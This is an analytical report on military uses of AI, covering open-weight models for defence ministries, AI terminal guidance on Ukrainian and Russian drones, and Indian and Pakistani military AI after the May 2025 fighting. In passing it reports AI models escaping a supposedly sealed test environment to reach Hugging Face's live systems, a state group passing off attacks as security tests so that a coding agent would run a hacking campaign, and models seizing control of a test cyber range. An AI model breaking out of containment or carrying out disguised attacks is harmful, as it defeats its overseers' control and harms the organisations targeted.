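Washington can block a state from buying Nvidia's chips, but Huawei is now a second supplier. Huawei says its Ascend systems could run K3.1 Pro from the day the weights came out, according to IT之家's *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署，2.8 万亿级 MoE 模型能力再进阶* (2026). A state that gets both the model and the chips from China escapes American control by relying on Chinese hardware. If its relations with China worsen, it still keeps what it has already installed.

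Leicht's figures imply that sixteen chips draw about 30 kilowatts. No vehicle could carry this equipment in normal service, so soldiers in the field would have to reach K3 over a radio link that the enemy can jam. A model with 13 billion parameters is over 200 times smaller than K3 and needs 6.5 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter. It fits on Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX, a module for robots and drones that has up to 16 gigabytes of memory and draws a few tens of watts at most. Such a model can translate a message or look something up in a repair manual without a connection, though it makes more mistakes than K3 would. A drone that only has to keep its camera on a tank needs far less, because its guidance runs on a small vision model.

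### From the download to a military system

*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a brief by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington (CSIS), explains why a defence ministry might prefer open weights even when it can buy better closed models. With open weights, the ministry can keep its secret data in house and switch contractors if the first one disappoints. CSIS compares this to buying helicopters, where the US Army once turned down a bid that was 3.6 billion dollars cheaper because it didn't offer enough of the technical data that other firms would need to maintain the aircraft. A closed model makes its buyer similarly dependent on the original supplier, since only the developer can alter it.

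A ministry must first choose a model. The most capable one may be too big for its hardware or weak in its language. Licences are a smaller obstacle than they appear. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes conditions on K3.1 Pro for companies that sell access to the model or build very large products on it, which would hardly affect an army running its own copy. Meta bans military uses of Llama but has little means of enforcing the ban against a foreign army. A model's origin is a harder problem. Testers can probe a Chinese or American model for hidden behaviour, but publishing the weights does not reveal everything the developer trained into them.

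Next the ministry has to prepare its data, which is slow because only people with security clearances can do it. They collect intelligence reports, manuals and records of past operations, remove errors and duplicates, and write model answers to typical questions. The ministry can use much of this material without training the model on it. In a method called retrieval, software searches a classified archive for relevant pages and adds them to the question before the model answers. The ministry can keep the archive up to date and control who sees which documents. Fine-tuning is better for conventions, such as the army's abbreviations or the layout of its reports. But a model trained on secret documents may repeat them, so the ministry must then guard the weights as closely as the documents.

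Fine-tuning all of K3's parameters would take several times the memory needed to run it, so engineers usually keep the original weights fixed and train a small additional set that adjusts the model's behaviour. Even then the whole model has to be in memory, which is a good reason to start from a smaller one.

Before anyone relies on the result, the ministry tests it on examples kept out of the training data. CSIS reports that invented facts are a "showstopper" for military adoption. Models that act on their own raise a further problem. Woodward and Rogoyski report Moonshot's own warning that K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous, as military orders often are.

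Finally, the ministry installs the model on machines with no internet connection, which spares it from vetting an outside developer. But keeping the machines isolated takes work. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was running in what it believed was a sealed test environment found an unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. A ministry that fine-tunes K3 for hacking would run a similar risk with less experience. It would also have to repeat most of these steps whenever it switched to a newer model.

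In an early example, researchers affiliated with the Chinese army presented ChatBIT in June 2024, which they had built on Meta's Llama-2-13b for battlefield intelligence and decision support. Llama 2 was about a year old by then, and 13 billion parameters was already a modest size. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, describes these purposes but gives no test results, so the case is better evidence of interest than of ability. The commentary also bears on the reaction test, since some Asian security analysts were worried but governments did not respond to ChatBIT directly. Japan's first policy on military AI and South Korea's defence AI research centre, both from 2024, were part of wider modernisation plans.

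A Chinese state-backed group used a rented model to run a large AI hacking campaign in 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how the operators passed the attacks off as security tests and had Anthropic's coding agent do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, a few of which they breached. Renting gave them a stronger model than any they could download, but Anthropic detected the campaign and published an account of it. If they had used a downloaded model, no developer would have been monitoring them. Defenders have used open-weight models too, and The Decoder reports that Hugging Face relied on them to fight off OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

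### Where being behind costs most

A model six months behind the frontier is good enough for most of an army's paperwork. The quality needed to translate captured documents, summarise reports and search archives doesn't rise when an enemy gets a better model. Semafor's columnist thinks open-weight models work well on simple, high-volume tasks where speed matters more than quality, and much of a headquarters' work is like that. An army also gains more from having such a model in every office than from having the best one in a few. Staff who plan operations should be more careful, since a convincingly worded mistake can get people killed, but newer models also make mistakes and need checking.

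In cyber operations, a model has to beat the opponent's defences, and being a few months behind can mean failing every time instead of succeeding every time. AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not build in a route to the goal. *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the two newest OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15 hours and cost 168 dollars. An army limited to the equivalent of GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed however much it spent.

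The test network had automatic protection but no human defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The gap between the models is still informative because all three faced the same network.

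Low cost makes up for some of the lag. AISI calculated that, at list prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. A state could make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help against many poorly protected targets, where one success in a hundred is worth having, but not against a network with a step that the model cannot get past. In a real network, every failed attempt may also alert the defenders.

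K3.1 Pro appears to have closed part of the gap. It scores 74.7 per cent on ExploitBench in the IT之家 table, where GPT-6 Astra scores 100. That is close to the 76 per cent that leading American models averaged in July, though the comparison is approximate because the numbers come from different testers. Since those American models were already out in July, the lag is at least three months.

Moonshot has also started to deliberately limit its models' hacking ability. It removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training, and the model solved 81.0 per cent of the company's own hacking test, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without the precautions, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Nobody has independently verified those figures. An intelligence service with its own collection of attack code could try to train the missing skill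 back in, but the states that most need a downloaded model are the least likely to have such a service. China's draft export rules would add a further restriction by banning the export of some AI hacking tools.

AISI regards the lag as a benefit for defenders, because those with access to the best closed models get a few months to repair their systems before anyone can download the same abilities. A state without that access doesn't get those months. How vulnerable this leaves it depends on its rival. If both rely on downloaded models, the lag gives neither much advantage, and the better-trained cyber force or larger stock of chips matters more. K3 may already be enough against a rival that leaves servers unpatched and default passwords unchanged, since the AI-run campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski examined succeeded through familiar weaknesses like these. The lag matters most when one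 side's ally gives it a closed frontier model with the safeguards removed and the other side has only what it can download.

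## Ukraine and Russia: cheap guidance modules on drones

Ukraine and Russia have fought a full-scale war since February 2022, and each has good reason to want better AI than the other. Much of the AI they use at the front runs on a circuit board smaller than a bar of soap and steers a drone over the last few hundred metres to its target. Engineers call this terminal guidance or last-mile navigation. Drones carry out more than 95 per cent of battlefield strikes, according to the former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov (quoted in Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), so even a modest change in their hit rate matters a great deal.

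### How terminal guidance works

The standard weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a quadcopter that a pilot flies through goggles that show its camera feed. It carries up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive and destroys itself on impact. The radio link to the pilot often fails just before the drone arrives, because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends. Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer who flew FPVs as a volunteer in the Donbas, describes in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* how he would climb above a target, point the drone at it and hope that inertia would carry it there.

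Jammers cut a drone's link to its pilot by broadcasting noise on the drone's frequencies. Russian units put small jammers around valuable equipment that block drones within about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government.

A guidance module takes over before the drone reaches that zone. The pilot finds a target, such as a moving truck, and flips a switch. A tracking algorithm then locates the truck in each new video frame, while a neural network corrects its outline as it turns or grows larger in the picture. A second algorithm flies the drone towards the truck. None of this needs a radio signal. The TFL-1 module, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, covers the final 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine,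 citing Le Monde, so the pilot can lock on from outside the jammed zone. At 100 kilometres an hour, the software flies the drone for only about 15 seconds.

Russia also has long-range jammers, which can break the link before the pilot has found a target to lock on to. A module that needs a person to choose the target cannot solve that problem. Another Ukrainian system, VGI-9, partly addresses it with a cruise-control mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area.

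The Fourth Law's module consists of a camera and a small computer board. Bondar puts its price at 50 to 100 dollars, and DroneXL (2026) reports a price of about 70 dollars in October 2025. Larger drones carry better computers. The German-designed Vector, which scouts for Ukrainian strike drones, uses a Jetson Orin, from a family of Nvidia modules that can run a small language model.

Cheap boards can run only small vision models, so Ukrainian companies train many specialised ones instead of a single large one. They save time by starting from publicly available models, which Ukraine has retrained on its own frontline footage, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The footage isn't public, but a defence ministry team called Avengers has labelled a large collection of it and lets vetted companies train on selected parts without taking the data away. Vision models like these don't count towards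 the training test.

### How often the drones hit

Bondar estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Her estimate is based on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, not on a trial. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on the figures, though some of them were selling modules. A strike counts as a hit if it lands within a "reasonable radius", so it may disable a tank without destroying it.

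The size of the gain depends heavily on the low starting point. Bondar's sources said that highly skilled pilots hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time without help. Jajcay recorded that 43 per cent of his team's sorties, which had no AI guidance, hit the target and exploded. The share fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when he included missions that the team had to refuse because of weather, faults or jamming.

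Jajcay's figures also allow a rough estimate of what guidance could add. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of his team's sorties. If a module had saved all of them and they had hit as often as the rest, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43 to 62 per cent. That is a good return on 70 dollars, but far less than the three- or fourfold improvement in Bondar's study. Guidance could also raise the hit rate by correcting pilots' mistakes, which this calculation leaves out.

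The early modules also disappointed many users. In June 2025, Stepanenko (2025) of the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, concluded in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that neither army was using AI drones at scale. After almost two years of testing, one Ukrainian manufacturer told reporters that the technology was still "raw", that drones lost moving targets, and that their cameras could not recognise anything at 500 metres. The manufacturers Bondar cited had claimed hits on vehicles moving at 64 to 80 kilometres an hour, but in September 2025 Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025) reported that the drones could not hit moving trucks.

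A year later, most of the modules tested could hit a moving vehicle without the pilot steering, at least on a test range. In September 2026 the Ukrainian defence ministry and Brave1, the state's defence technology accelerator, ran the first large trial in which every module faced the same task. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving vehicle from more than 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) reports that six of the seven companies passed, which required two hits in up to three attempts.

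That result fits Bondar's 70 to 80 per cent, since a module with a 75 per cent hit rate would pass such a test 84 per cent of the time. But a module with a 50 per cent hit rate would pass half the time, so a pass is weak evidence about any one product. RBC-Ukraine describes no jamming or decoys in the scenario. The trial is still much better evidence than The Fourth Law's first ten test launches, all of which hit. A module with a true hit rate of 80 per cent would hit ten out of ten about one time in nine.

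Ukrainian officials also say that AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold since January, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. They give no starting number, and the increase could come entirely from buying more modules. The increase also fits poorly with DroneXL's claim that last-mile targeting was already standard across Ukraine's FPV fleet in October 2025. The two claims could both be true if, as Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, short-range FPVs got guidance on a large scale in 2025, while the fixed-wing drones that hunt supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front got it only in spring 2026. Axe thinks guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that frustrated Jajcay.

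### What a hit costs

A drone that hits more often can cost less per hit even if it costs more to buy. Jajcay puts the materials for one sortie at about 500 dollars, and a guidance module adds about 70. The table shows the average cost of a hit, which is the cost of a sortie divided by the hit rate, for three estimates of how well guidance works. The second estimate uses the makers' claim that guidance produces two to four times as many hits. Defence Matters reports this claim but warns that nobody has published independent test data.

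| Basis for the hit rates | Hit rate without guidance | Hit rate with guidance | Cost per hit without | Cost per hit with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bondar's interviews (midpoints) | 15% | 75% | $3,300 | $760 |
| Makers' claim, from the same starting point | 15% | 30–60% | $3,300 | $950–1,900 |
| Jajcay's unit, with jamming losses removed | 43% | 62% | $1,160 | $920 |

The module pays for itself in every row, with savings ranging from a fifth to more than three-quarters. For a pilot as good as those in Jajcay's unit, it would break even by raising the hit rate from 43 to 49 per cent. Current prices may be lower. Defence Matters lists a Vyriy-10 drone with the TFL-1 already fitted at 18,500 hryvnias, about 450 dollars.

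These sums leave out the crew, the reconnaissance drone that finds the target and the quarter of FPVs that, by Jajcay's count, never take off because of a technical fault. They also don't show whether an FPV was the right weapon. Jajcay notes that a mortar shell costs less than 100 dollars and that his team never struck anything out of a mortar's range. At 760 dollars per hit, the guided drone is cheaper only if a mortar needs more than seven shells for the same result.

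Guidance also saves manpower, which Ukraine has less of than Russia. A standard course for FPV pilots lasts about five weeks, and Jajcay doubts the quality of its graduates. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in less than a day, according to Bondar.

### What Russia fields, and with whose chips

Russia put machine vision on its Lancet-3 attack drone in 2023, before Ukraine had anything similar. The guidance worked unevenly. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. Russian companies began mass-producing a cheaper homing drone, the Tyuvik, in May 2025.

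Ukrainian engineers who examined captured examples of Russia's V2U drones found no equipment for an operator to control them, but enough computing power to recognise targets on board. Bondar's April 2026 CSIS report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat and keeps developing it despite the civilian casualties. Stepanenko describes what appears to be the same drone, with coloured wings so that others in its group can recognise it, and reports that Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 a day in the spring of 2025.

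Ukraine has been more cautious. DroneXL reports that a person still picks every target for The Fourth Law's drones, and that Ukraine keeps people in charge of choosing targets for long-range strikes because those drones spend hours over civilian areas. One expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* also warns that on a 200-kilometre flight without contact, an error could turn the drone against friendly forces or civilians.

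The V2U's computer is an Nvidia Jetson, one of many American parts found in Russian drones. Bondar's 2026 study covers 705 AI-related components recovered from these drones. American companies supplied 57 per cent of the processors, 69 per cent of the memory and 38 per cent of the sensors. Chinese companies supplied less than 9 per cent of the total. Most of the parts are ordinary commercial electronics, which smugglers can move far more easily than the tens of thousands of large chips that frontier training requires. Russia's suppliers of AI servers also rely on grey-market imports, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*.

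An Asia Times commentary describes a larger Chinese role, with smuggled or Chinese chips in the tablets that Russian troops carry. Both accounts could be true, because Bondar's figures cover drones and assign each part to the country where its maker is headquartered, regardless of who resold it. Ukraine built 96 per cent of the drones its forces used in 2024, but China has banned selling it key drone and microelectronic components.

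### Language models on both sides

Both armies also use AI to process text and speech. Griselda, a Ukrainian system, transcribes intercepted Russian calls, picks out names, places and equipment, and puts the results on Delta, the military's shared digital map. Its founder told Bondar that it cuts human labour by about 99 per cent. For other analysis, Ukraine buys American software. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* credits Palantir's tools, which combined commercial satellite images with classified intelligence, with helping Ukraine strike Russian positions precisely during the liberation of Kherson.

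Russian developers download their language models. They adapt Mistral, Qwen and Llama, along with YOLO vision models, and run them on closed military networks, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. T2COM (2025), a US Army publication, reports that Russian networks use language models to spread disinformation abroad, though it judges Russia's use of AI-enabled weapons "varied, but insufficient".

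Neither country has a national model near the frontier. Ukraine's digital ministry announced in late 2025 that its national language model would start from Google's open-weight Gemma, so Ukraine fails the training test. Russia comes closer, since the state-controlled bank Sberbank says it trained its GigaChat 3 models from scratch. But no Russian model is among the fifty top-ranked models that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The Russian government doesn't claim to be competing. Its national AI strategy names the United States and China as the leaders and concentrates on applications, partly because Russia has little access to advanced computing.

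Russia's computing target shows how far behind it is. The strategy calls for increasing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second) by 2030. That equals about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips if Russia counts the low-precision arithmetic used to train AI, or about 15,000 if it counts the high-precision arithmetic used by traditional supercomputers. China already has at least 231,000 by the *Blueprint*'s count.

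President Vladimir Putin has said that defence and the security services must rely exclusively on Russian AI, and in February 2026 he created a commission whose tasks include developing domestic language models. But in December 2025 the Russian technology entrepreneur Igor Ashmanov warned Putin's human rights council that officials were using better Western models for their daily work and would inevitably leak state secrets.

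### Whether AI deserves the credit

Both armies also turned to fibre-optic drones to get around jamming in 2024 and 2025, when machine vision was failing them. These drones trail a thin cable that no jammer can affect. By Jajcay's account, one with 10 kilometres of cable costs about twice as much as a radio drone, or roughly 1,000 dollars. At that price, even if it never missed, it would cost more per hit than a guided drone that hits 62 per cent of the time. But fibre-optic drones worked when the guidance modules did not, and Stepanenko found Ukraine racing to match Russia's production of them.

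Decoys are harder to deal with. Both sides deploy inflatable tanks and fake guns, and a tracker will follow a fake tank as well as a real one if the pilot has selected it. Software that recognises targets by itself can learn to spot known decoys, but Ukrainian engineers have to keep retraining it as Russian methods change.

A higher hit rate may also make less difference on the battlefield than one would expect. Most of Jajcay's sorties were follow-up strikes on targets that another weapon had already hit. *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, a page from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes an analyst speaking on the podcast *The General and the Journalist*. The analyst attributes Ukraine's recent success in holding off Russian attacks partly to drones, but much more to better coordination of drones, infantry and artillery. Horowitz made the same point about the tanks used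 in 1940.

Advantages do not last long either. Ukraine announced its own version of the Lancet-3 in February 2024, a few months after the Russian drone's vision system appeared, and showed drones with machine vision in March. Russia is now trying to copy Delta. Bondar reports that an enemy can replicate drone hardware within weeks, though encrypted software takes much longer. Gains can also disappear without the enemy copying anything. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* describes a long, steep fall in the success rate of one of Ukraine's main long-range drones before signs of recovery in June 2026. The Australian Army Research Centre therefore treats the speed at which an army can design, build and adapt drones as a main factor in how well it fights.

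This is a race by the reaction test, since each side keeps responding to what the other has fielded. The main cost is the drones themselves. Ukraine's first order of AI-enhanced drones, in 2024, was for 10,000, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Russia is increasing production of faster drones as Ukraine gets better at shooting them down. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's claim that internal Russian documents show 12 billion dollars of planned spending on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027. Zelenskyy has an interest in making the threat look large. If the figure is right, Russia will spend almost exactly as much on these weapons in one year as it would need to pass the spending test for frontier AI.

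## India and Pakistan after the May 2025 fighting

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and in May 2025 they fought for four days. Gunmen had killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April. India blamed militants based in Pakistan, and Pakistan denied any involvement. On the night of 6 May India launched Operation Sindoor, striking nine sites that it described as militant camps. Pakistan struck Indian bases in response, India struck Pakistani airfields, and the fighting stopped on 10 May. The Indian army later gave an unusually detailed account of the AI it had used. India also trains its own language models, so the pair is a good test of whether a war with a neighbour pushes a state to pursue frontier AI.

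### What India trains

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of 10,372 crore rupees, a little over a billion dollars. According to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*, about half a billion dollars is for computing and a little over 200 million is for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build applications. Private firms own most of the chips, and the mission subsidises start-ups and researchers who rent them.

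Counts of these chips differ, with Financial Express reporting more than 45,000 by June 2026. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* gives more than 38,000 from three rounds of bidding and forecasts a total above 50,000. Even 50,000 would be a sixtieth of the 3 million in Leicht's benchmark, and Indian developers have to share them. In July 2026 the IT minister told Parliament that the government had chosen 20 model proposals, 12 of them for large language models, and granted 9.3 million chip-hours to 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Mistral used nearly two-thirds as many chip-hours for a single model.

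The whole mission costs about 200 million dollars a year, less than 2 per cent of the 12.5 billion that the spending test requires. India could afford the 12.5 billion, so it fails the test largely by choice.

The result of the training test is less clear. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up and the best-known developer in the mission, released Sarvam-M in May 2025 after fine-tuning it from a Mistral model. Business Standard's *Why Sarvam's new 105B model marks a shift* recounts how critics asked whether a model with a French base could count as sovereign. Sarvam then trained two models from scratch on Indian machines and released their weights in early 2026. The table compares them with the newest models from the mission. The scores come from *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on every developer's models.

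| Model | Parameters | From scratch? | Training data (tokens) | Artificial Analysis score, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 24 billion | No, built on Mistral Small | – | 8 |
| Sarvam 30B | 32 billion | Yes | 16 trillion | 12 |
| Sarvam 105B | 106 billion | Yes | 12 trillion | 18 |
| EKA-1 (Socket AI) | 26 billion | Not stated | 7.5 trillion | – |
| Dhīr 2B and 5B (ZenteiQ) | 2 and 5 billion | Yes | – | – |

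India therefore passes the training test, but it is a long way from the frontier. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Sarvam 105B uses about 10 billion of its parameters for each token, so its main training run took roughly 7 × 10^23 operations. That is about 1/140 of Schwab and colleagues' threshold of 10^26. The estimate leaves out fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and failed experiments, but even a tenfold increase would leave the model well below the threshold.

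Sarvam 105B scored 18 in Artificial Analysis's evaluation, behind four open-weight models of similar size, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at 33 and the Chinese GLM-4.5-Air at 23. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that the model beats GLM-4.5-Air on most tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The results need not conflict, since Sarvam chose its own benchmarks and Artificial Analysis includes harder practical work. On one test of command-line use, Sarvam 105B solved 1.5 per cent of the tasks and GLM-4.5-Air solved 20.5 per cent. Artificial Analysis also found that both Sarvam models often guess when they should decline to answer, which is a serious fault for an army, given how CSIS describes the military's attitude to invented facts.

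Sarvam's ambitions have since become more modest. According to Kanchwala's *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, the company released an update on 22 November 2026 that it places in the "Flash-Lite" class of small, cheap models, and no outside tester has verified the update's scores. The compressed version fits on one 96-gigabyte graphics card, so an Indian ministry could run it on an isolated machine far more easily than it could run Kimi K3.

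Six days earlier the company had opened Token Factory, a service that runs models for Indian customers on machines in India. *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that six of the eight models on offer were Chinese, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, and only one was Sarvam's. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar told critics that the company had obtained these chips without government support. Bordoloi defends the service as a way to pay for research, and thinks India should build services on AI rather than chase OpenAI or DeepSeek in a race that is too expensive to enter late. India's leading model developer now earns money from Chinese weights, so its customers are exposed to China's draft export rules.

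### What the Indian army used

Nearly everything public about AI in Operation Sindoor comes from one press briefing in October 2025. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who had run the army's information systems during the fighting, said that about 23 applications combined data from radars, drones and satellites into a single picture for commanders. Small language models helped sort the data. According to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), officers used AI to assess threats and to review events from the previous three hours, and a person stayed involved in every decision.

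The most important tool was probably the Electronic Intelligence Collation and Analysis System. Every radar and radio has a recognisable signature. The Indian army trained the system on 26 years of Pakistani signals and on records of where each piece of equipment had moved and which unit held it. When a sensor picked up a matching signal in May 2025, the army could use the system to estimate which unit was transmitting and where it would be.

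As quoted in The Tribune's *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor*, General Sahni's best-known claim is about predicting where a gun or missile unit would be along the border, but the headline presents it as a hit rate. A shell can still miss a gun whose position was predicted correctly. Sahni did not say how many predictions the army had checked, how it had checked them, or how near a prediction had to be to count as accurate. No outsider has confirmed the figure, and the army has an interest in reporting a high one.

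Reports of the same briefing also differ on how far ahead the army's weather application, which helps artillery allow for wind over Pakistani territory, could forecast. The range was 72 hours according to Rediff and 48 hours according to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation*.

None of these tools required a frontier model. The signals system is a specialised application, and its value comes from data that no foreign company could have sold to India. Sahni also promised a military large language model within six months, but the reports give neither its size nor its base model, so his promise is not evidence that the army trains models from scratch.

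Sareen (2025), in *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia*, credits home-grown AI with giving India "a clear operational edge". His evidence can't separate AI's contribution from that of missiles, aircraft and air defences, and he repeats Indian claims about damage rather uncritically. He reports that India had no significant air losses, although its chief of defence staff acknowledged weeks after the fighting that Pakistan had shot down Indian jets. His list of eight damaged Pakistani airbases counts two of them twice, since Nur Khan is the base at Chaklala and Shahbaz is the base at Jacobabad.

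### What Pakistan buys and builds

Pakistan relied on imports. Indian forces displayed fragments of Chinese PL-15 air-to-air missiles and Turkish drones after the fighting, according to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau. Some of these weapons may contain AI, but a buyer of a finished missile does not learn how to train its software. Sareen found no conclusive evidence that Pakistan used AI widely in combat.

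Pakistan's own AI programmes are small. Yasir Hussain and Dalir Khan, two Pakistani analysts who wrote in The News International before the fighting, list an air force centre for AI and computing, an army centre for emerging technologies and a 2018 grant of 1.67 million dollars for three robotics projects. They put the annual budget of India's defence AI agency at 12 million dollars, which is larger than the Pakistani grant but still only a thousandth of what the spending test requires. In February 2026 the Pakistani air force held a large exercise built around AI, electronic warfare and drones that fly alongside crewed aircraft.

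Pakistan has not announced a plan to train a frontier model, and it could not afford a frontier programme. Its national AI policy, which the cabinet approved in July 2025, focuses on teaching people to use AI and on funding start-ups.

India's military AI tools pass the test of being a reaction to a rival, but its language models have a different justification and do not. Indian officers built the signals system from Pakistani data, and the military adopted an AI roadmap after the fighting. Sahar Khan, an independent analyst, writes in the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* that the Pakistani army invests in AI-enabled surveillance, cyber operations and drones mainly to counter India's growing advantage. Hussain and Khan of The News International see the same motive. Both accounts are analysts' judgements, not budget documents.

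Neither government cites the other when it funds large models. The official reasons for supporting Sarvam, given in the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), are Indian languages, public services and less dependence on foreign AI, with no mention of Pakistan. S. Krishnan, the most senior official in India's IT ministry, has said that foreign proprietary models may carry Indian data abroad and learn from it, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*. Hindustan Times' *Sarvam rivals ChatGPT, Claude with AI models customised for India* reports that Sarvam co-founder Vivek Raghavan told the AI summit in Delhi that "sovereignty matters much more in AI than building the biggest models".

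Sahni came closest to linking the two programmes. When reporters asked about China's help to Pakistan and its AI capabilities, he replied that the army was not targeting any particular country and that its work fitted the IndiaAI Mission. If a rival is driving India to build large models, it is more likely to be China than Pakistan, which has none.

### How AI could make the next crisis worse

India and Pakistan are racing over military applications of AI, which could affect conventional stability even if neither ever trains a frontier model. Nuclear weapons worsen the problem through the stability–instability paradox, in which each side may feel safer starting a smaller fight because it believes the other will avoid nuclear war.

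Better targeting could encourage escalation. An army that can find the enemy's launchers may expect to win quickly, and an army that fears being found may want to fire before it loses its own. Khan argues that this pressure could affect nuclear decisions even if AI is never used in a nuclear system, because leaders who think the enemy is tracking their command posts may escalate early. But better targeting could also limit escalation. Accurate intelligence can reassure a government that the other side isn't preparing to attack, and a precise strike kills fewer people and so creates less pressure for revenge. Sareen believes that India's AI helped it avoid uncontrolled escalation. The fighting did stop after four days, but by then strikes had moved from alleged militant camps to airbases.

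Cheap drones make it easier for a government to act against a rival. Indian officials said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 of them across the border in one night in May 2025. A government that would hesitate to risk a pilot can send a drone to test the other side's radar, and Khan notes that such crossings are now routine. It may also be unclear who launched a drone, especially when militants and smugglers fly them too.

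Faster systems leave people less time to check for errors. Khan describes how a misread radar signal could set off an automated response before any politician hears of it. Officers may also trust the machine too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias faded among those who knew more. The participants were ordinary adults under no threat, but the result suggests the risk is highest in an army that has just given new tools to officers with brief training.

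The chance of choosing a wrong target also grows with the number of strikes. If the 94 per cent accuracy figure is right and errors are independent, an army striking 20 places has a 71 per cent chance of choosing at least one wrongly. An analysis in South Asian Voices, a publication of the Stimson Center in Washington, makes a similar point and adds that old signals data may direct a fast system to outdated targets.

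The worst mistake would be to hit a nuclear weapon by accident. Some missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and conventional rocket launchers can look like nuclear ones on sensors. If India struck what it thought was ordinary artillery, Pakistani leaders might see the strike as an attempt to disarm them. This risk exists without AI. One of the airbases India struck in May 2025 is close to Pakistan's nuclear command centre, and there is no sign that India used software to choose it. A targeting system that recommends more sites in less time would make such a strike more likely unless its designers specify which places it must avoid.

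### Lin-Greenberg's drone wargames

These mechanisms are theoretical, and several could work in either direction. The best experiments on drones are in political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022). Teams of national security professionals played versions of the same crisis game that differed only in whether the other side shot down a crewed aircraft or a drone, so he could attribute differences in their responses to the type of aircraft.

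Teams that lost a drone responded with less force than teams that lost a crew. The players were also more willing to send drones than crews on dangerous missions. Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones make confrontations more frequent but help keep each one from growing.

Drones raise the total risk of a wider fight if the increase in incidents outweighs the lower risk of each one. Suppose, for illustration, that two neighbours shoot down two crewed aircraft a year and that each loss has a 20 per cent chance of starting a wider fight. The expected number of wider fights is 0.4 a year. If they switch to drones and shoot down 20 a year, with a 3 per cent chance each time, the expected number is 0.6. The total rises because there are ten times as many incidents, while each is almost seven times less likely to escalate. The real effect depends on how many more flights a government would order,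 which no experiment has measured.

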